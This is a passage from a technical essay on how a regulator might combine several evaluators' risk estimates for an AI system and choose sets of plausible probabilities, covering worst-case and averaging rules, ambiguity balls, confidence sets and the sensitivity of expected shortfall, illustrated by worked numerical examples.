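To see the reason for the condition, suppose attackers will use one of two routes. One evaluator is certain they will use the first, and the other is certain they will use the second. Let $Y_1$ be a loss of 1 if they use the first route and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_2$ be the same for the second route. Each evaluator rates one loss at 1 and the other at 0, for an average of 0.5. A cautious regulator who does not know whom to trust rates both at 1, for an average of 1. The condition allows disagreement to raise the regulator's average above the evaluators' averages in this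 way, and only forbids disagreement from making the regulator *less* worried than the evaluators it consulted.

Ordinary unanimity does not prevent this. Suppose the first evaluator says only that the first route is at least as likely as the second, and the second evaluator says the reverse. The only distribution consistent with both views gives each route probability 0.5. A regulator who adopts it rates $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ at 0.5 each. But each evaluator, taking the worst case, rates one of them at 1 and the other at 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Both evaluators therefore consider a sure loss of 0.75 no worse than the average of their ratings for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, while the regulator, whose average is 0.5, considers it worse.

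This regulator in effect trusts whichever evaluator is less worried about the loss in question. Crès and colleagues reject the result as an "optimistic mix of the pessimistic views". Both evaluators admit they are unsure about the routes, and the regulator is unsure about the evaluators, yet the regulator ends up with a precise probability.

The overlap is sometimes the right answer, though. Suppose one evaluator has strong evidence that a risk is no higher than 0.9%, and another has strong evidence that it lies between 0.5% and 3%. If both are right, the risk is between 0.5% and 0.9%, and the system meets a 1% limit. The rule of Crès and colleagues works from the upper figures of 0.9% and 3%, so the system fails unless the second evaluator's weight is below about 5%. *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion by the Steiner point* (Basili and Chateauneuf, 2020) instead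 starts from the distributions that experts have in common and takes a kind of geometric centre of them as the consensus. Which treatment is better depends on what an evaluator means by a range. The regulator should look for the overlap if the evidence excludes everything outside each range, but the overlap may be an accident if a range merely reflects the evaluator's hesitation.

### The three evaluators again

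For the running example, suppose each evaluator's weight must be at least $w$, where $w$ is at most one third. The worst case gives the first two evaluators exactly $w$ and the third everything else:

$$0.1w + 0.5w + 2(1 - 2w) = 2 - 3.4w \quad \text{per cent}.$$

| Minimum weight $w$ | Assessed risk | Meets the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the maximum) | 2% | No |
| 0.1 | 1.66% | No |
| 0.2 | 1.32% | No |
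| 0.294 | 1.00% | Just |
| 1/3 (the average) | 0.87% | Yes |

The system passes only if $w$ is at least about 0.294, which means the regulator must be confident that the most worried evaluator deserves no more than about 41% of the weight. The assessed risk is also a mixture of the average and the maximum, with a weight of $3w$ on the average, so the system fails if the regulator puts more than about 12% of the weight on the maximum.

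So a small amount of caution about the weights is enough to stop the release. Two regulators with the same estimates could choose 0.25 and 0.3, and only the second would approve the system. The theorem doesn't determine which choice is right. As Crès and colleagues explain, $\Lambda$ may reflect both what the decision-maker knows about the experts' reliability and how much they dislike uncertainty. But the rule does provide a number, $w$, that a regulator can publish before it sees any estimates.

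*Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) also treats the aggregation itself as ambiguous. It studies how to allocate research funds when experts disagree about a technology's potential. In its model, spending can change the experts' probabilities, much as a developer's safeguards change risk estimates.

### Weights for ranks and for groups

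A regulator that doesn't want to judge individual evaluators could sort their estimates and weight them by position, such as lowest, middle and highest. Liu and colleagues work out which properties lead to which weights, starting from rules that respond properly to changes of unit, constant additions and higher estimates. If such a rule must also add up exactly across any two losses, it gives each evaluator a fixed weight. The fixed weights belong to ranks instead if the rule must treat evaluators interchangeably but needs to add up only when the evaluators rank the two losses' risks in compatible orders. A rule that treats evaluators interchangeably and always adds up must be the equal-weighted average.

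The median is a rank-based rule with all its weight on the middle position. It gives 0.5% in the running example, so the system passes easily. Discarding the highest and lowest of the three estimates as outliers gives the same result. But Liu and colleagues also show that a rank-based rule is subadditive across all losses only if its weights never decrease as rank increases, and the median breaks this condition.

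Taking the median of the evaluators' estimates can violate subadditivity, as value at risk can. Suppose there are three possible harms, and each evaluator gives a different one a 2% chance and the other two no chance. The median estimate for each harm is zero, so each passes any limit. But all three evaluators expect 0.02 harms in total, so the median for the total is 0.02, which fails any limit below 0.02. Liu and colleagues prefer to require subadditivity only of the individual risk measures, not of the aggregation. The example shows the danger of this approach, because every evaluator uses the expected loss, which is subadditive, and the combined rule still approves three harms separately but rejects them together.

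Amarante and Ghossoub (2021), in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures*, generalise further by giving a weight to every *group* of evaluators. These weights form a *capacity*, $\nu$, which rises from 0 for nobody to 1 for everyone but need not add up. In the running example, the combined risk in per cent is

$$0.1 + 0.4\,\nu(\{2,3\}) + 1.5\,\nu(\{3\}).$$

Suppose three evaluators estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. All three support the first 0.1 percentage points, the second and third support the next 0.4, and only the third supports the last 1.5. The estimates can be combined by multiplying each of these amounts by the weight of the group that supports it, then adding the results. If every group has a weight of 1, even a group of one evaluator, the result is the maximum, 2%. If majorities have a weight of 1 and smaller groups have 0, it is the median, 0.5%. If each group's weight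 is its share of the evaluators, it is the average, about 0.87%.

Amarante and Ghossoub call these rules non-linear pools and characterise them with one axiom and a mild regularity condition. Their class includes the rules of Crès and colleagues, every coherent risk measure, and value at risk. Risk measures fit in this class because each state of the world can be treated as an expert who is certain that it will happen. A quantile of the loss is then a quantile of the experts' opinions. This generality leaves the regulator with more to choose, since three evaluators require six group weights and ten require 1,022.

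### Can another evaluator lower the risk?

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, derive the worst case from a different starting point. In their framework, a risk measure has two inputs, the loss $X$ and the set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions under consideration, and both can change. They write the result as $\Psi(X|\mathcal{Q})$ and consider three axioms:

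- *Uncertainty aversion*: enlarging $\mathcal{Q}$ never lowers the assessed risk.
- *Scenario monotonicity*: if $X$ is no riskier than $Y$ under each distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, it is no riskier overall.
- *Scenario upper bound*: the assessed risk is never above the highest risk under any single distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$.

A regulator does not need all three. Uncertainty aversion and the upper bound together imply

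$$\Psi(X|\mathcal{Q}) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} \Psi(X|P).$$

Each distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ forms a subset of $\mathcal{Q}$ on its own, so by the first axiom the assessed risk is at least as high as the risk under each distribution. By the third axiom, it is no higher than the highest of these risks, so it equals the highest. Scenario monotonicity can replace the third axiom if a loss that is certain to be $s$ always has a risk of $s$.

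Averages satisfy the second and third axioms, so the argument for using the worst case instead depends entirely on the first, uncertainty aversion. Suppose a fourth evaluator, with better access to the system than the others, joins the panel in the running example and estimates the risk at 0.2%. The average falls from 0.87% to 0.7%. Uncertainty aversion rules out any such decrease, however good the new evaluator's evidence is. Fadina and colleagues concede that a risk manager may reasonably want to lower the assessment when a loss looks safe under a new scenario. Liu and colleagues drop the axiom because they think it can make assessments too conservative.

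The axiom is more plausible for a list of possibilities than for a list of opinions. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that the regulator cannot rule out, discovering another possibility gives the regulator no reason to be less cautious. Reassuring evidence should instead remove distributions from the set. If the fourth evaluator shows that the third misread a test, the regulator can delete the 2% estimate, and the maximum falls to 0.5%. This is consistent with the axiom, which forbids the regulator from being reassured by an additional opinion that gives no reason to discard the earlier ones.

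A practical advantage of that restriction is that a developer can't lower the combined estimate by hiring more evaluators. Suppose the third evaluator had said 5%, which makes the average 1.87%. Adding three evaluators who say 0.1% would lower the average to 0.98% but leave the maximum at 5%.

The developer would benefit from leaving evaluators out instead. Fadina and colleagues describe a similar situation in banking, where the regulator chooses the risk measure and firms choose their own models. The firms' choice is limited because their models must pass tests against past data. No such test exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an AI regulator who adopts the worst case also needs rules about which evaluators a developer must include.

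### Vetoes, outliers and exaggeration

If the regulator uses the highest estimate, any evaluator whose estimate exceeds the 1% limit can block a release alone. Adding evaluators also makes the regulator more likely to reject an acceptable system. Suppose a system is acceptable, but each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly putting its risk above the limit. The chance that at least one does so is 27% with three evaluators and 65% with ten.

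Averaging gives limited protection against a veto by one evaluator when the limit is low, because an estimate can be far above a 1% limit but at most one percentage point below it. In a panel of fifty with equal weights, one evaluator can push the average above the limit by claiming a risk of more than 50%, even if the other forty-nine report zero. An evaluator who wants to lower the average can do no more than report zero. In the running example, the first evaluator would lower it by only 0.03 percentage points by doing so.

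Evaluators may exaggerate without malice. Suppose each of the three wants the regulator's final figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate, and they know the regulator will take an average. The first two want a lower figure, so they report zero. The third reports 6%, which brings the average to 2%, their own estimate. None of them can then bring the average closer to their own estimate by changing their report. The regulator believes it is averaging the evaluators' estimates, but its figure is the highest of them, and all three reports are false.

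With the same motives, evaluators have no reason to lie under the maximum. The third evaluator gets 2% by reporting honestly, and the other two cannot lower the result. The median also gives them no reason to lie, because the second evaluator gets 0.5% and neither of the others can move the result towards their own view. But an evaluator determined to stop the release can do so under the maximum by claiming slightly more than 1%. If the other two report honestly, the claim must exceed 2.4% under the average, and no claim is large enough under the median.

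The median's resistance to outliers is a drawback when an evaluator gives an extreme estimate because they found something the others missed. If two evaluators have run standard tests and the third has discovered a way around the safeguards, the third estimate deserves the most attention. A formula that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish this evaluator from an alarmist one. A regulator should therefore ask for the reasons behind an extreme estimate before discarding or adopting it, and show them to the other evaluators, who may revise their own estimates.

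### Shared evidence and separate evidence

Three estimates may not represent three independent judgements. Suppose the first two evaluators relied on the same set of tests. A regulator who counts them as one source would average their figures to get 0.3%, then average that with the third evaluator's 2% to get 1.15%, and the system fails. With group weights, the regulator could also give the first two evaluators together no more weight than either has alone. Suppose that weight is one half, the third evaluator alone also has one half, and the third together with either of the first two has full weight. The combined risk is then 1.25%. Duplicated evidence does not affect the maximum, since repeating an estimate cannot raise it.

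A deeper problem is that both the average and the maximum can understate the risk when evaluators have separate evidence. Suppose everyone initially puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 1%. Two evaluators then run different tests, and each finds a warning sign that raises their estimate to 2%. If the tests are independent given whether the system is dangerous, someone who knew both results would apply both updates and reach about 4%. The average and the maximum are both 2%. Every rule that respects unanimity also gives 2%, and a rule that satisfies the upper bound axiom of Fadina and colleagues cannot give 4%.

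The error can also go the other way. If each test had lowered the estimate from 1% to 0.5%, the two together would justify about 0.25%. A regulator who calls the maximum cautious is therefore assuming that the evaluators have mostly seen the same evidence. The remedy is to have the evaluators exchange their findings before giving final estimates. Any remaining disagreement will then be about how to interpret the evidence, a kind of disagreement that a set of priors represents well.

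### Pooling before or after measuring risk

Whether the regulator averages the evaluators' probabilities or their final figures matters for expected shortfall (ES) but not for expected loss. For example, one evaluator might give a harm of size 1 a probability of 0%, and another might give it 5%. As before, the 97.5% ES is 40 times the probability, up to a maximum of 1.

- *Pool first.* The average probability is 2.5%, and its ES is 1.
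- *Measure first.* The evaluators' ES values are 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5.

The second evaluator's ES reached its maximum at 2.5%, so the remaining 2.5 percentage points of that estimate had no effect. Pooling the estimates before computing ES lets those points count. If no evaluator's estimate exceeds 2.5%, as in the running example, the order does not matter.

Fadina and colleagues prove that pooling first never gives a lower ES than averaging afterwards. The reason is visible in a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev,

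$$\mathrm{ES}_u(X) = \min_x \left\{ x + \frac{1}{1-u}\,E_P\big[\max(X - x,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

For each fixed $x$, the expression in braces is linear in the probabilities. Its minimum over $x$ is therefore concave, which means that its value at an average of the probabilities is at least the average of its values. The VaR of the pooled estimate, by contrast, can be above or below the average of the evaluators' VaRs. Estimates of 0% and 6% give 97.5% VaRs of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while the pooled probability of 3% gives a VaR of 1. Estimates of 0% and 4% give the same average, but the pooled probability of 2% gives a VaR of 0.

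Fadina and colleagues use this as a new argument for coherent measures. They call a measure *ambiguity sensitive* if pooling first never lowers the risk, and leaves it unchanged for an event whose probability everyone agrees on. If an ambiguity-sensitive measure is also monotone and translation-invariant, depends only on the distribution of the loss, and adds up for losses that always rise and fall together, it must be coherent. ES meets these conditions and VaR does not. People unconvinced by the arguments for subadditivity may find this a better reason to prefer ES, if they accept that disagreement should not make a pooled assessment more lenient.

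Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend measuring the risk under each evaluator's distribution before combining, because they think that pooling the distributions smooths away too much of the risk. For ES, however, pooling raises the figure, and can even take it above the maximum of the separate estimates. Suppose one evaluator is certain that a system will cause ten deaths, and another thinks there is a 1.25% chance of twenty deaths and otherwise none. Both distributions have a 97.5% ES of 10, so the average and the maximum are both 10. In the equally weighted pool, the worst 2.5% of cases consists of one quarter with twenty deaths and three quarters with ten, which gives an ES of 12.5. Someone who sees only the pooled distribution still cannot tell which evaluator believed what.

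This also limits when a regulator can use bottom-line figures in place of full sets. The figures are enough when each $\rho_i$ is a worst-case expectation and the regulator pools the sets behind them. However, a regulator who wants the ES of the pooled estimates needs the estimates themselves.

*Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2023) also considers whether cautious rules should combine the distributions before or after measuring risk. One rule measures the risk under each distribution and takes the highest, as Max-ES does. The other builds a single distribution at least as severe as all of them and measures its risk. For example, suppose one evaluator gives a system a 1% chance of killing ten people, and another gives it a 0.1% chance of killing a thousand. The combined distribution uses the higher chance of reaching each number of deaths,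 so it has a 0.9% chance of ten deaths and a 0.1% chance of a thousand. The 99% ES is 10 for the first evaluator and 100 for the second, so Max-ES gives 100, while the combined distribution gives 109.

Building the distribution first never gives a lower figure than taking the highest of the evaluators' risk figures, for any measure that respects the ordering used to build it. The two methods always agree for VaR. For ES, Mao and colleagues show that they agree if the distribution is built using a less demanding comparison of severity, based on the average harm above each level, and the set of evaluators' distributions contains every weighted average of its members. The advantage of building a distribution is that a regulator can use it with any risk measure and in simulations. The disadvantage is that it may not match any evaluator's beliefs.

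Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2018), in *Convex risk measures for the aggregation of multiple information sources and applications in insurance*, build a central distribution instead of a severe one. It minimises the total squared distance to the experts' distributions, weighted by each expert's credibility. The risk is then a worst-case expectation with a penalty for moving away from this centre. A single parameter controls the caution, much like $\beta$ in the entropic risk measure.

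The centre depends on how they measure distance, and they mainly use the *Wasserstein* distance, which for a single quantity compares quantiles. If a regulator applies it directly to the harm, the central distribution averages the evaluators' quantiles rather than their probabilities. With estimates of 0% and 5%, it has a 5% chance of *half* the harm, and its 97.5% ES is 0.5, the same as measuring each evaluator's ES first and then averaging. With the three evaluators and equal weights, it has a 0.1% chance of the full harm, a 0.4% chance of two thirds of it and a 1.5% chance of one third. This may be sensible for insurance claims, which come in all sizes. For a harm that either happens or does not, it assigns probability to partial harms that all the evaluators consider impossible.

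## How wide should the set of plausible probabilities be?

A set of priors built only from evaluators' estimates leaves out the possibility that all the evaluators are wrong. If a regulator had only the first evaluator's estimate of 0.1%, the set would contain only that figure, and the system would easily meet a 1% limit. If the regulator doubts the evaluator's whole analysis, it has to add other priors. For a harm that either happens or does not, a worst-case rule then depends only on the *upper probability*, the highest probability that any prior in the set gives to the harm. The rule can therefore approve or reject the same system on the same evidence, depending on how far the set extends above 0.1%.

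### If the analysis is wrong

The simplest way to widen the set is to let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution be anything at all:

$$\{(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

Statisticians call this *$\varepsilon$-contamination*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s on data in which an unknown source has corrupted some of the observations. A regulator can interpret $\varepsilon$ as the chance that the evaluator's analysis is worthless.

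In the worst case, $Q$ makes the harm certain, so an estimate of $p$ becomes an upper probability of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and a 1% limit, the system passes only if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.9%, so the regulator must be more than 99% sure that the analysis is sound. Better test results hardly help, because lowering the estimate from 0.1% to zero would raise the largest permitted $\varepsilon$ only from about 0.9% to 1%.

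The upper probability is never less than $\varepsilon$, so with a limit of one in a million, $\varepsilon$ has to be below one in a million whatever the tests show. Few people would claim that fewer than one in a million of their analyses contain a fatal mistake. This is a good reason for the FAA to refuse to rely on calculation alone when it requires a probability of one in a billion.

When harm comes in several sizes, the worst-case expectation is $(1-\varepsilon)E_P[X] + \varepsilon \max X$. In the example with two kinds of incident, the expected number of deaths is 1.1 and the largest possible loss is 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the worst-case expectation is about 11.1 deaths, and 10 of these come from the contamination. If the regulator thinks an unforeseen incident could kill a million people, the figure becomes about 10,000. It then depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and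 the largest possible loss, neither of which the evaluator estimated.

The regulator could restrict $Q$. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a general version in which $Q$ comes from a chosen set of distributions. If the regulator believes that the chance of harm is at most 10% even when the analysis is wrong, the system passes with an $\varepsilon$ of up to about 9%. But the regulator needs some basis for the 10% other than the analysis in doubt.

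### Balls around an estimate

*Distributionally robust optimization* is the study of decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets defined by such averages stay wide no matter how much data people collect. For instance, an expected loss of 1.1 deaths is compatible with an 11% chance of ten deaths, which is ten times the chance of any incident in the example.

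Researchers therefore turned to *balls*, which contain every distribution within some radius $r$ of a reference distribution. One common measure of distance is relative entropy, also called *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The entropic risk measure charges a penalty for moving away from the reference, whereas a KL ball allows free movement up to the radius and none beyond it. For a yes-or-no harm with reference probability $p$, the ball contains every probability $q$ with

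$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le r.$$

If $p = 0.1\%$ and $r = 0.01$, then at $q = 0.82\%$ the first term is about 0.0171 and the second is about $-0.0071$, so their sum is about equal to the radius. The largest probability of harm in the ball is therefore about eight times $p$, and the system still meets a 1% limit.

KL divergence is not symmetric, however. If we swap $p$ and $q$ in the formula and keep the same radius, the upper probability becomes 1.35% and the system fails. Kuhn and colleagues call the swapped version a *likelihood* set because, when $p$ is the observed frequency, the set contains the probabilities that make the observed data likely enough.

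*Wasserstein balls* use a different distance, which depends on how much probability moves and how far. The ball contains every distribution we can make from the original by moving probability, as long as the amounts moved, each multiplied by the distance it moves, add up to at most $r$. If the distance between harm and no harm is 1, the upper probability is $p + r$.

The sets differ most for events that the reference treats as very unlikely or impossible:

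| Set, with $\varepsilon$ or $r$ equal to 0.01 | Upper probability if $p = 0.1\%$ | If $p$ is one in a million | If $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 1.10% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| KL ball | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0% |
| Likelihood set (KL swapped) | 1.35% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Wasserstein ball | 1.10% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The KL ball can multiply a probability of 0.1% by eight and a probability of one in a million by almost 1,600, but it leaves zero at zero. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes keeping zero probabilities at zero as a well-known shortcoming. Like expected shortfall, a KL ball therefore gives no protection against a kind of harm that the reference distribution leaves out. A Wasserstein ball can move probability to outcomes that had none. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) gives this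 as one reason to prefer Wasserstein balls for rare yes-or-no events, since they guard against failures that are missing from a small sample.

A Wasserstein ball requires someone to decide how far a normal year is from a catastrophe. Suppose we measure distance in deaths and set the radius at one death. An incident that kills a million people, which the reference excludes, may now have a probability of about one in a million, because moving that much probability a million deaths away uses up the whole radius. The larger the disaster, the less likely it has to be. The worst-case expected number of deaths rises from 1.1 to 2.1. It would rise by exactly one for any other reference distribution, as long as larger losses are possible. For a regulator who limits expected deaths, using this ball therefore has the same effect as lowering the limit by one death.

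The extra protection can also be excessive. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) studies planning problems in which rare extreme events make Wasserstein balls too conservative, and adds a KL term to counter this.

Even a small radius can permit a large change in the tail of the loss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this for both KL and Wasserstein distance by constructing pairs of distributions, one for testing and one for deployment. In one pair, the level that the loss exceeds with a one-in-a-million chance is about 13.8 in testing and at least 23.8 in deployment. Both distances between the two distributions are below 0.0001 because only two parts in a million of the probability have moved. An evaluator can therefore show that deployment closely resembles testing on average without showing that the worst cases are similar.

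### Using data to set the radius

If an evaluator has relevant data, the set can be a *confidence set*. The evaluator chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and builds the set by a method that misses the truth in at most that share of repeated studies. Suppose 300 independent trials produce no harm. The evaluator can keep every probability $q$ under which such a clean record would have at least a 5% chance:

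$$(1-q)^{300} \ge 0.05.$$

The upper probability is 0.99%, so the system just passes. The set is almost identical to the likelihood set in the table with $p = 0$ and $r = 0.01$, so the radius now has a meaning. But the result depends on the error rate. The upper probability falls to 0.76% at a 10% error rate and rises to 1.52% at 1%, where 300 trials are no longer enough to pass.

Statistical theory can help with choosing the shape of the set. Kuhn and colleagues report that, with large samples, likelihood sets give the least conservative upper bound on the expected loss for a given error rate, meaning how often the bound may fail. This is an objective reason to prefer likelihood sets to other shapes once someone has chosen the error rate.

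Wasserstein balls need much more data to contain the whole true distribution. When an outcome has $d$ measurements and $d$ is more than two, halving the radius takes about $2^d$ times as many observations. With ten measurements, that is about 1,024 times as many. The standard guarantee also assumes that the probability of extreme outcomes falls very quickly with their size, but whether it does is what a regulator worried about catastrophes most wants to know. We can reduce the data needed by measuring only the total loss, so that $d = 1$, but the guarantee still depends on the assumption about extremes.

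Many researchers choose the radius by trial and error instead. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a range of radii and selects one for which the worst-case figure is at least as high as the average loss in at least 90% of validation batches. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists validation and confidence sets as ways to choose the radius, and adds a third, treating it as a design parameter that trades robustness against conservatism. The third option makes the trade-off most explicit. Validation works for losses that occur often enough to appear in the batches, but it cannot show that a radius is too small to account for a catastrophe that has never happened.

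### What happens outside the set?

A *prediction set* is a set of outcomes, rather than probabilities, that is guaranteed to contain the next outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For instance, an evaluator might look at 99 comparable deployments, find that the worst caused ten deaths, and predict that the next will cause at most ten. If the order of the hundred cases carries no information, the new one has at most a 1% chance of being worse than all the others, so $\alpha = 1\%$.

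Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the worst-case expected loss when this guarantee is all we know. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}$ be the largest loss inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ the largest loss outside it. The answer is

$$\ell_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(\ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}},\, 0).$$

To see why, imagine an opponent who chooses the worst possible distribution. The opponent must put at least $1-\alpha$ of the probability inside the set, and puts it on the worst outcome there. The remaining $\alpha$ can go anywhere, so if the worst outcome outside the set is worse still, the opponent puts the $\alpha$ on it, which adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two outcomes. Otherwise, the opponent puts the $\alpha$ on the worst outcome inside the set too.

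If the largest loss outside the set is 1,000 deaths, the worst-case expectation is $10 + 0.01 \times 990 = 19.9$. If it is a million deaths, the worst-case expectation is about 10,010. The coverage guarantee is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. As with contamination, someone has to supply the maximum loss from outside the data. Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\varepsilon$, except that the distribution inside the set is also unknown. The worst case therefore puts nearly all the probability on ten deaths, although most of the 99 deployments may have killed nobody.

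A simpler policy is to ignore outcomes outside the set and plan for the worst one inside it. Wang and Dobriban cite earlier work by Kiyani and colleagues showing that this is the best policy for someone who cares only about a quantile of the loss. For a regulator, it has the main defect of value at risk, because the assessment stays at ten deaths however bad the remaining 1% of cases might be. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, Wang and Dobriban find that their method makes fewer critical mistakes than this policy, especially when errors outside the set cause large losses.

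The practical guarantee is also limited because it is an average over cases. A set that covers 99% of all uses could still fail for most uses by skilled attackers if they make up less than 1% of users.

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) connects confidence sets to a choice between acting and holding back. Losses range from 0 to 1. An analyst recommends an action and reports an upper bound $R$ on its loss, using a method whose bounds hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The decision-maker also has a safe default with a known loss $C$, and adopts the recommendation only if $R \le C$.

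When the bound holds, the decision-maker loses at most $C$, either because $R \le C$ or because they chose the default. When it fails, they lose at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha = C + \alpha(1-C).$$

Suppose the severe harm has a loss of 1, and the regulator considers withholding the system as bad as a 1% chance of that harm, so $C = 0.01$. The usual $\alpha$ of 5% guarantees only that the expected loss will not exceed 0.0595, almost six times the loss from withholding. To bring that bound below 0.02, the regulator needs an $\alpha$ of about 1%. A conventional confidence level can therefore be far too low for a threshold on rare, severe harm.

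Andrews and Chen also prove that, for any recommendation with a valid bound, minimising the worst-case loss over some confidence set gives a bound at least as tight. This does not identify the right confidence set, and validity alone is a weak requirement. An analyst could ignore the data, report a bound of 1 at random 95% of the time and zero otherwise, and still satisfy the definition at $\alpha = 5\%$. The decision-maker would then adopt even a disastrous recommendation one time in twenty. For losses with no maximum, Andrews and Chen use another kind of certificate, which limits the average ratio of the loss to the reported bound.

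### When every distribution is plausible

If a regulator admits every distribution to avoid choosing a width, the resulting *vacuous* set gives any conceivable harm an upper probability of 100%. Every system that could cause the harm then fails any limit below 100%, whatever its safeguards.

Test results cannot help either, because a vacuous set remains vacuous after any amount of data, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) notes. For example, one prior in the set assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that each trial has a 99% chance of harm. A thousand harmless trials would be extremely unlikely under that prior, but not impossible, so updating by Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of priors to a committee with one opinion per member. In a vacuous committee,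 some members never change their minds, including the most pessimistic ones, whose opinions determine the worst-case result.

Philosophers call this problem *inertia*, and it raises a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. When there is no evidence, a very wide set of probabilities seems honest, but it prevents learning. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains that the ways out appear to require going beyond the evidence, because someone has to exclude priors before there is any evidence against them.

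Statisticians have a compromise called a *near-ignorance* set. Before any trials, it allows the probability of harm to be anything from 0 to 100%. After $N$ trials with $n$ harms, the range is

$$\frac{n}{N+s} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{n+s}{N+s}.$$

We get the upper end by adding $s$ imaginary trials, all of them harmful. With no harms observed, the system meets a 1% limit after 99 trials if $s = 1$, after 198 if $s = 2$ and after 990 if $s = 10$. More trials therefore narrow the set, but $s$ determines how quickly. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which is about engineering components that fail simultaneously, concludes that the set narrows too fast with $s = 2$ when there have been no failures. That is a judgement about how much a record without failures should reassure us, and such records are usual for catastrophic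 harms.

The same formula relates the contamination level $\varepsilon$ to the number of trials $N$. If $P$ is the observed frequency, the upper end of the interval is $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = s/(N+s)$. This gives a regulator a principled way to reduce $\varepsilon$ as evidence arrives. But even with $s = 1$, meeting a limit of one in a million would take almost a million harmless trials.

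### Can any method avoid a value judgement?

Each of these methods still requires the regulator to choose something that affects the width of the set. A confidence set needs an error rate, a validation test needs a target such as 90%, and a near-ignorance set needs a value for $s$. The regulator could also remove priors that the evidence has made improbable, but would have to decide how improbable a prior must be before it is removed. Even a regulator who cares only about accuracy has to weigh approving dangerous systems, which happens more often with a narrow set, against rejecting safe ones, which happens more often with a wide set.

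The axioms of decision theory don't specify how wide the set should be. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a textbook chapter on robust decisions in economics, points out that the axioms behind variational preferences don't determine the penalty for alternative priors, just as the axioms of expected utility don't determine anyone's utility function.

*Distributions or Quantiles* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the judgement about width explicit by studying sets that combine data with stress scenarios and the opinions of experts or regulators. One of these sets places a floor and a cap on expected shortfall. The floor excludes distributions whose tails are too mild for a serious stress test, and the cap excludes those whose tails are too severe to be credible. If a regulator assesses a system by the same expected shortfall and the cap binds, the worst case equals the cap the regulator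 chose in advance.

It may be more useful to calculate how wide the set must be before the decision changes. Under a 1% limit, the first evaluator's estimate of 0.1% allows approval with contamination of up to 0.90%. The maximum is 0.50% for the second evaluator's estimate of 0.5%, and only 0.13% for the three evaluators' average of 0.87%. The third evaluator's estimate of 2% exceeds the limit even without contamination. A regulator who thinks that about one analysis in 200 contains a fatal mistake would approve the system on the first evaluator's figure, only just approve it on the second's, and reject it on the average. The regulator can also look at the distribution that causes the rejection and ask whether it is believable. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* recommends this check, although the worst-case distribution depends on how the decision-maker values the outcomes and is not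 meant as a forecast.

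## Can the tail of the loss be estimated from tests?

The sets of priors in the previous section mostly start from an estimate or from data. For an AI system, much of the data comes from tests, which reveal common losses far better than rare ones. Expected shortfall (ES) can depend heavily on rare losses, so a regulator who limits ES needs to know how much a finite number of tests can reveal about them.

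### Two meanings of "robust"

So far, "robust" has meant allowing for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Statisticians also use the word for an estimate that changes little when the data change little. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) warns against confusing the two senses, and He and colleagues want a regulator's risk measure to be robust in both. ES is a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, so it is robust to errors within that set, but it is not robust in the statistical sense.

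*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) divides risk measurement into two steps, estimating the loss distribution from data and then applying a risk measure to it. Suppose an evaluator simulates 1,000 deployments, and the worst twenty cause ten deaths each. The 99% value at risk (VaR) and the 99% expected shortfall (ES) are both 10. If the evaluator adds one more simulation and it ends in 1,000 deaths, VaR is still 10, but ES rises to about 109 because ES averages roughly the ten worst results.

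In a large sample, if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the results is replaced by a loss $z$ above VaR, ES changes by about

$$\varepsilon\left[\frac{z - \mathrm{VaR}_u}{1-u} + \mathrm{VaR}_u - \mathrm{ES}_u\right].$$

This grows in proportion to $z$ without limit, whereas the effect on VaR stops growing once $z$ is above VaR.

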